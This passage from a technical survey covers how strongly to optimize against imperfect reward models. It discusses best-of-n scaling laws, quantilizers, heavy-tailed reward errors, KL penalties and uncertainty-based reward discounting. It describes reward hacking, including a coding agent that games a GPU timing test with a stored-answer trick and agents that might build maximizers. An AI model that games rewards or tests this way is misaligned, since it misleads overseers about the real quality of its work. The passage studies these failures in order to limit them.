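The decline in gold reward also rules out independent normal noise as the full explanation for the proxies' errors. With such noise, any increase in proxy reward would raise the expected true reward by a fixed fraction of that increase, equal to the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the scores, so true reward would keep rising. The proxies must have had errors of another kind, such as systematic overvaluation of certain responses.

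### Choosing how hard to optimize

There may be a best amount of optimization even in theory. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which simple or random behavior is safe but a highly capable agent pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective tends to cause a catastrophe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

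Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the right amount to the data behind the reward model. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*, no policy can improve on the reference by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *p* is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to the prompt.

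The first limit comes from selection. The best of *n* normal draws is about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above the mean, and picking it uses a KL divergence of roughly log *n*. The second comes from the data, because *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses and provide no information about the rest. If *p* is one in 1,000, 300,000 comparisons can support a KL budget of about 6.4, and ten times as many raise it only to 8.7. Nobody knows *p* for a real dataset, so the theory is more useful for deciding how fast to increase the budget than for choosing its initial size.

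To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and trained much smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of *n*, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true reward. This value grew roughly with the square root of log *M*. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but for the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fits about as well. The pattern also held, somewhat less tightly, when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

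They could find each peak because they had the true reward. A designer usually doesn't have it, and *MONA* (2025) notes that the right strength is especially hard to judge when the overseer can't detect gaming. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes obtaining true rewards for a small calibration sample and using them to set the strength.

Changing the selection rule can make the choice of *n* less important. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that ordinary best-of-*n* achieves an optimal win rate if *n* is well tuned, but that its performance can decline if *n* is too large. A version that penalizes moving too far from the reference policy avoids this decline.

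Choosing among candidate actions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, may not help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this method on robot-control models that chose among 75 candidates. No single level of randomness gave both the most safe task completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error.

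### What the quantilizer's guarantee leaves out

A bound relative to the base distribution gives less protection when that distribution already includes bad behavior. Suppose 2% of a coding agent's ordinary attempts at a fast GPU kernel use the stored-answer trick and get the highest scores. A 10% quantilizer uses the trick 20% of the time, a 1% quantilizer always uses it, and best-of-100 uses it 87% of the time. Milder optimization reduces the gaming but can't fix the timing test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise concludes that designers need to limit optimization and improve the reward together.

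*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering *q* seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the agent fails, possibly with no earlier sign of trouble. In the kernel example, reported speed would keep improving as *q* fell from 10% to 1%.

The proof also requires hidden costs that are never negative. Carey extends it to cases where the proxy can underestimate an action's value by a limited amount, but the guarantee fails if there is no limit in either direction. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100. These effects average zero, but the top 10% of actions by proxy reward might all be harmful. In that case, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee.

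Carey's experiments gave mixed results. He trained quantilizers to imitate the best-scoring fraction *q* of human demonstrations in three games, each with a flawed proxy reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, which taught a full optimizer to fall over. Quantilizers did better than full optimizers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, at *q* = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those, a pinball game, had only 380 demonstrations, so a 1% quantilizer would have had about four to learn from.

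Repeated choices are a further difficulty. Suppose an agent causes 1 million units of harm if it takes a risky step three times in a row, and the base distribution takes that step 1% of the time. The base distribution's expected harm is 1 unit. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately at 10% may take the step up to 10% of the time, raising the expected harm to as much as 1,000 units. Quantilizing whole three-step plans at 10% would keep the expected harm to 10 units or less.

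However, quantilizing whole plans loses most of the benefit on long tasks. Over 100 independent choices with normally distributed scores, a 10% quantilizer gains 1.75 standard deviations per choice if it treats each one separately, but only 0.18 per choice if it picks from the top 10% of complete plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilization to repeated decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the policy. The method assumes that hidden harms are independent, so it doesn't cover harm that depends on a combination of steps, as in the example.

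A satisficing agent might also build a maximizer, since a maximizer is very effective at reaching a threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very rare under its base distribution. If a person in the agent's position would build a maximizer once in 100,000 decisions, a 10% quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. This reply is weaker for an agent whose job is training other models, because building an optimizer is then a normal action. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilize too.

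### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single response can become, but a KL penalty limits only an average, so it can allow a very rare response to become enormously more likely. This matters if the reward's errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than *t* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true quality.

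Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³. A policy could behave exactly like the reference policy 99% of the time and write responses with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. This would raise the average proxy reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15. Writing one response in 10,000 with an error above 100,000 would give the same gain with a divergence of 0.0024. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 15 points would require a divergence of at least 112.

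In the first case, responses with a probability of one in a billion have become ten million times as likely. A 10% quantilizer could make them at most ten times as likely, but it can still select for such errors instead of quality. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random from all responses scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to its starting level, and high scores come almost entirely from errors. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, true quality can keep rising as optimization gets stronger.

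These theorems show that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. When they searched directly for high-reward token sequences, the best they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and gained only about 0.02 points. They therefore think the decline that Gao and colleagues observed probably happened because the errors weren't independent of quality. Their search covered only a tiny share of possible responses, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

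A capped reward has no heavy tail, and combining it with a KL penalty gives a bound like the quantilizer's. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the best penalized policy can't make any response more than *e*^(1/β) times as likely as before. This limit is about 10 when β is 0.43 and 22,000 when β is 0.1. Capping is less suitable when the true objective has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if every large loss counted the same.

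### Discounting only the doubtful rewards

Another approach, as in the weighting method of Ono and colleagues, is to reduce a reward only where there is reason to doubt it. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several value estimators, collects several annotators' ratings, and scores each action by

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)},$$

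where μ is the average estimated value, σ_m the disagreement among the estimators and σ_h the disagreement among the annotators. The other symbols are weights, and β here has nothing to do with the KL penalty. With the paper's default settings, the denominator is 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action with an estimated value of 8 and a disagreement of 1 from each source scores 2.67. An action with a value of 5 and disagreements of 0.1 scores 4.17, so the agent prefers it.

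In the largest of Singha's grid-world tests, an agent had to cross a ten-by-ten grid to a goal while avoiding three traps that paid a misleading reward. Discounting rewards based on disagreement reduced trap visits over the last 100 episodes from about 4,290 to 274 (93.6%). Measuring disagreement without discounting rewards barely helped. In a smaller grid, measuring alone lowered trap visits from 16.2 to 13.5 per episode, while full discounting lowered them to about zero.

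The discounting agent avoided the traps, but in the smaller grid it may not have learned to reach the goal. Its average true return there was −4.0, exactly what an agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps of an episode, at a penalty of 0.1 per step, without reaching the goal. This is better than the −19.8 of the agent that exploited the trap, but it is hard to reconcile with Singha's description of the discounting agent as learning to reach the goal.

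The test also made the doubtful rewards easy to find, because one of the simulated annotators gave much more variable ratings at the traps than elsewhere, so their disagreement revealed the traps. Real annotators may agree on a mistaken rating, such as a preference for confident but wrong answers, and the formula would then barely change the reward. The method also took two to three times as much computation to train.

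Similar methods exist for language models. The cautious ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested also lower scores when reward models disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same pessimism to best-of-*n* sampling with a single reward model, which avoids training several. The paper notes that ensembles reduce reward gaming but don't eliminate it.
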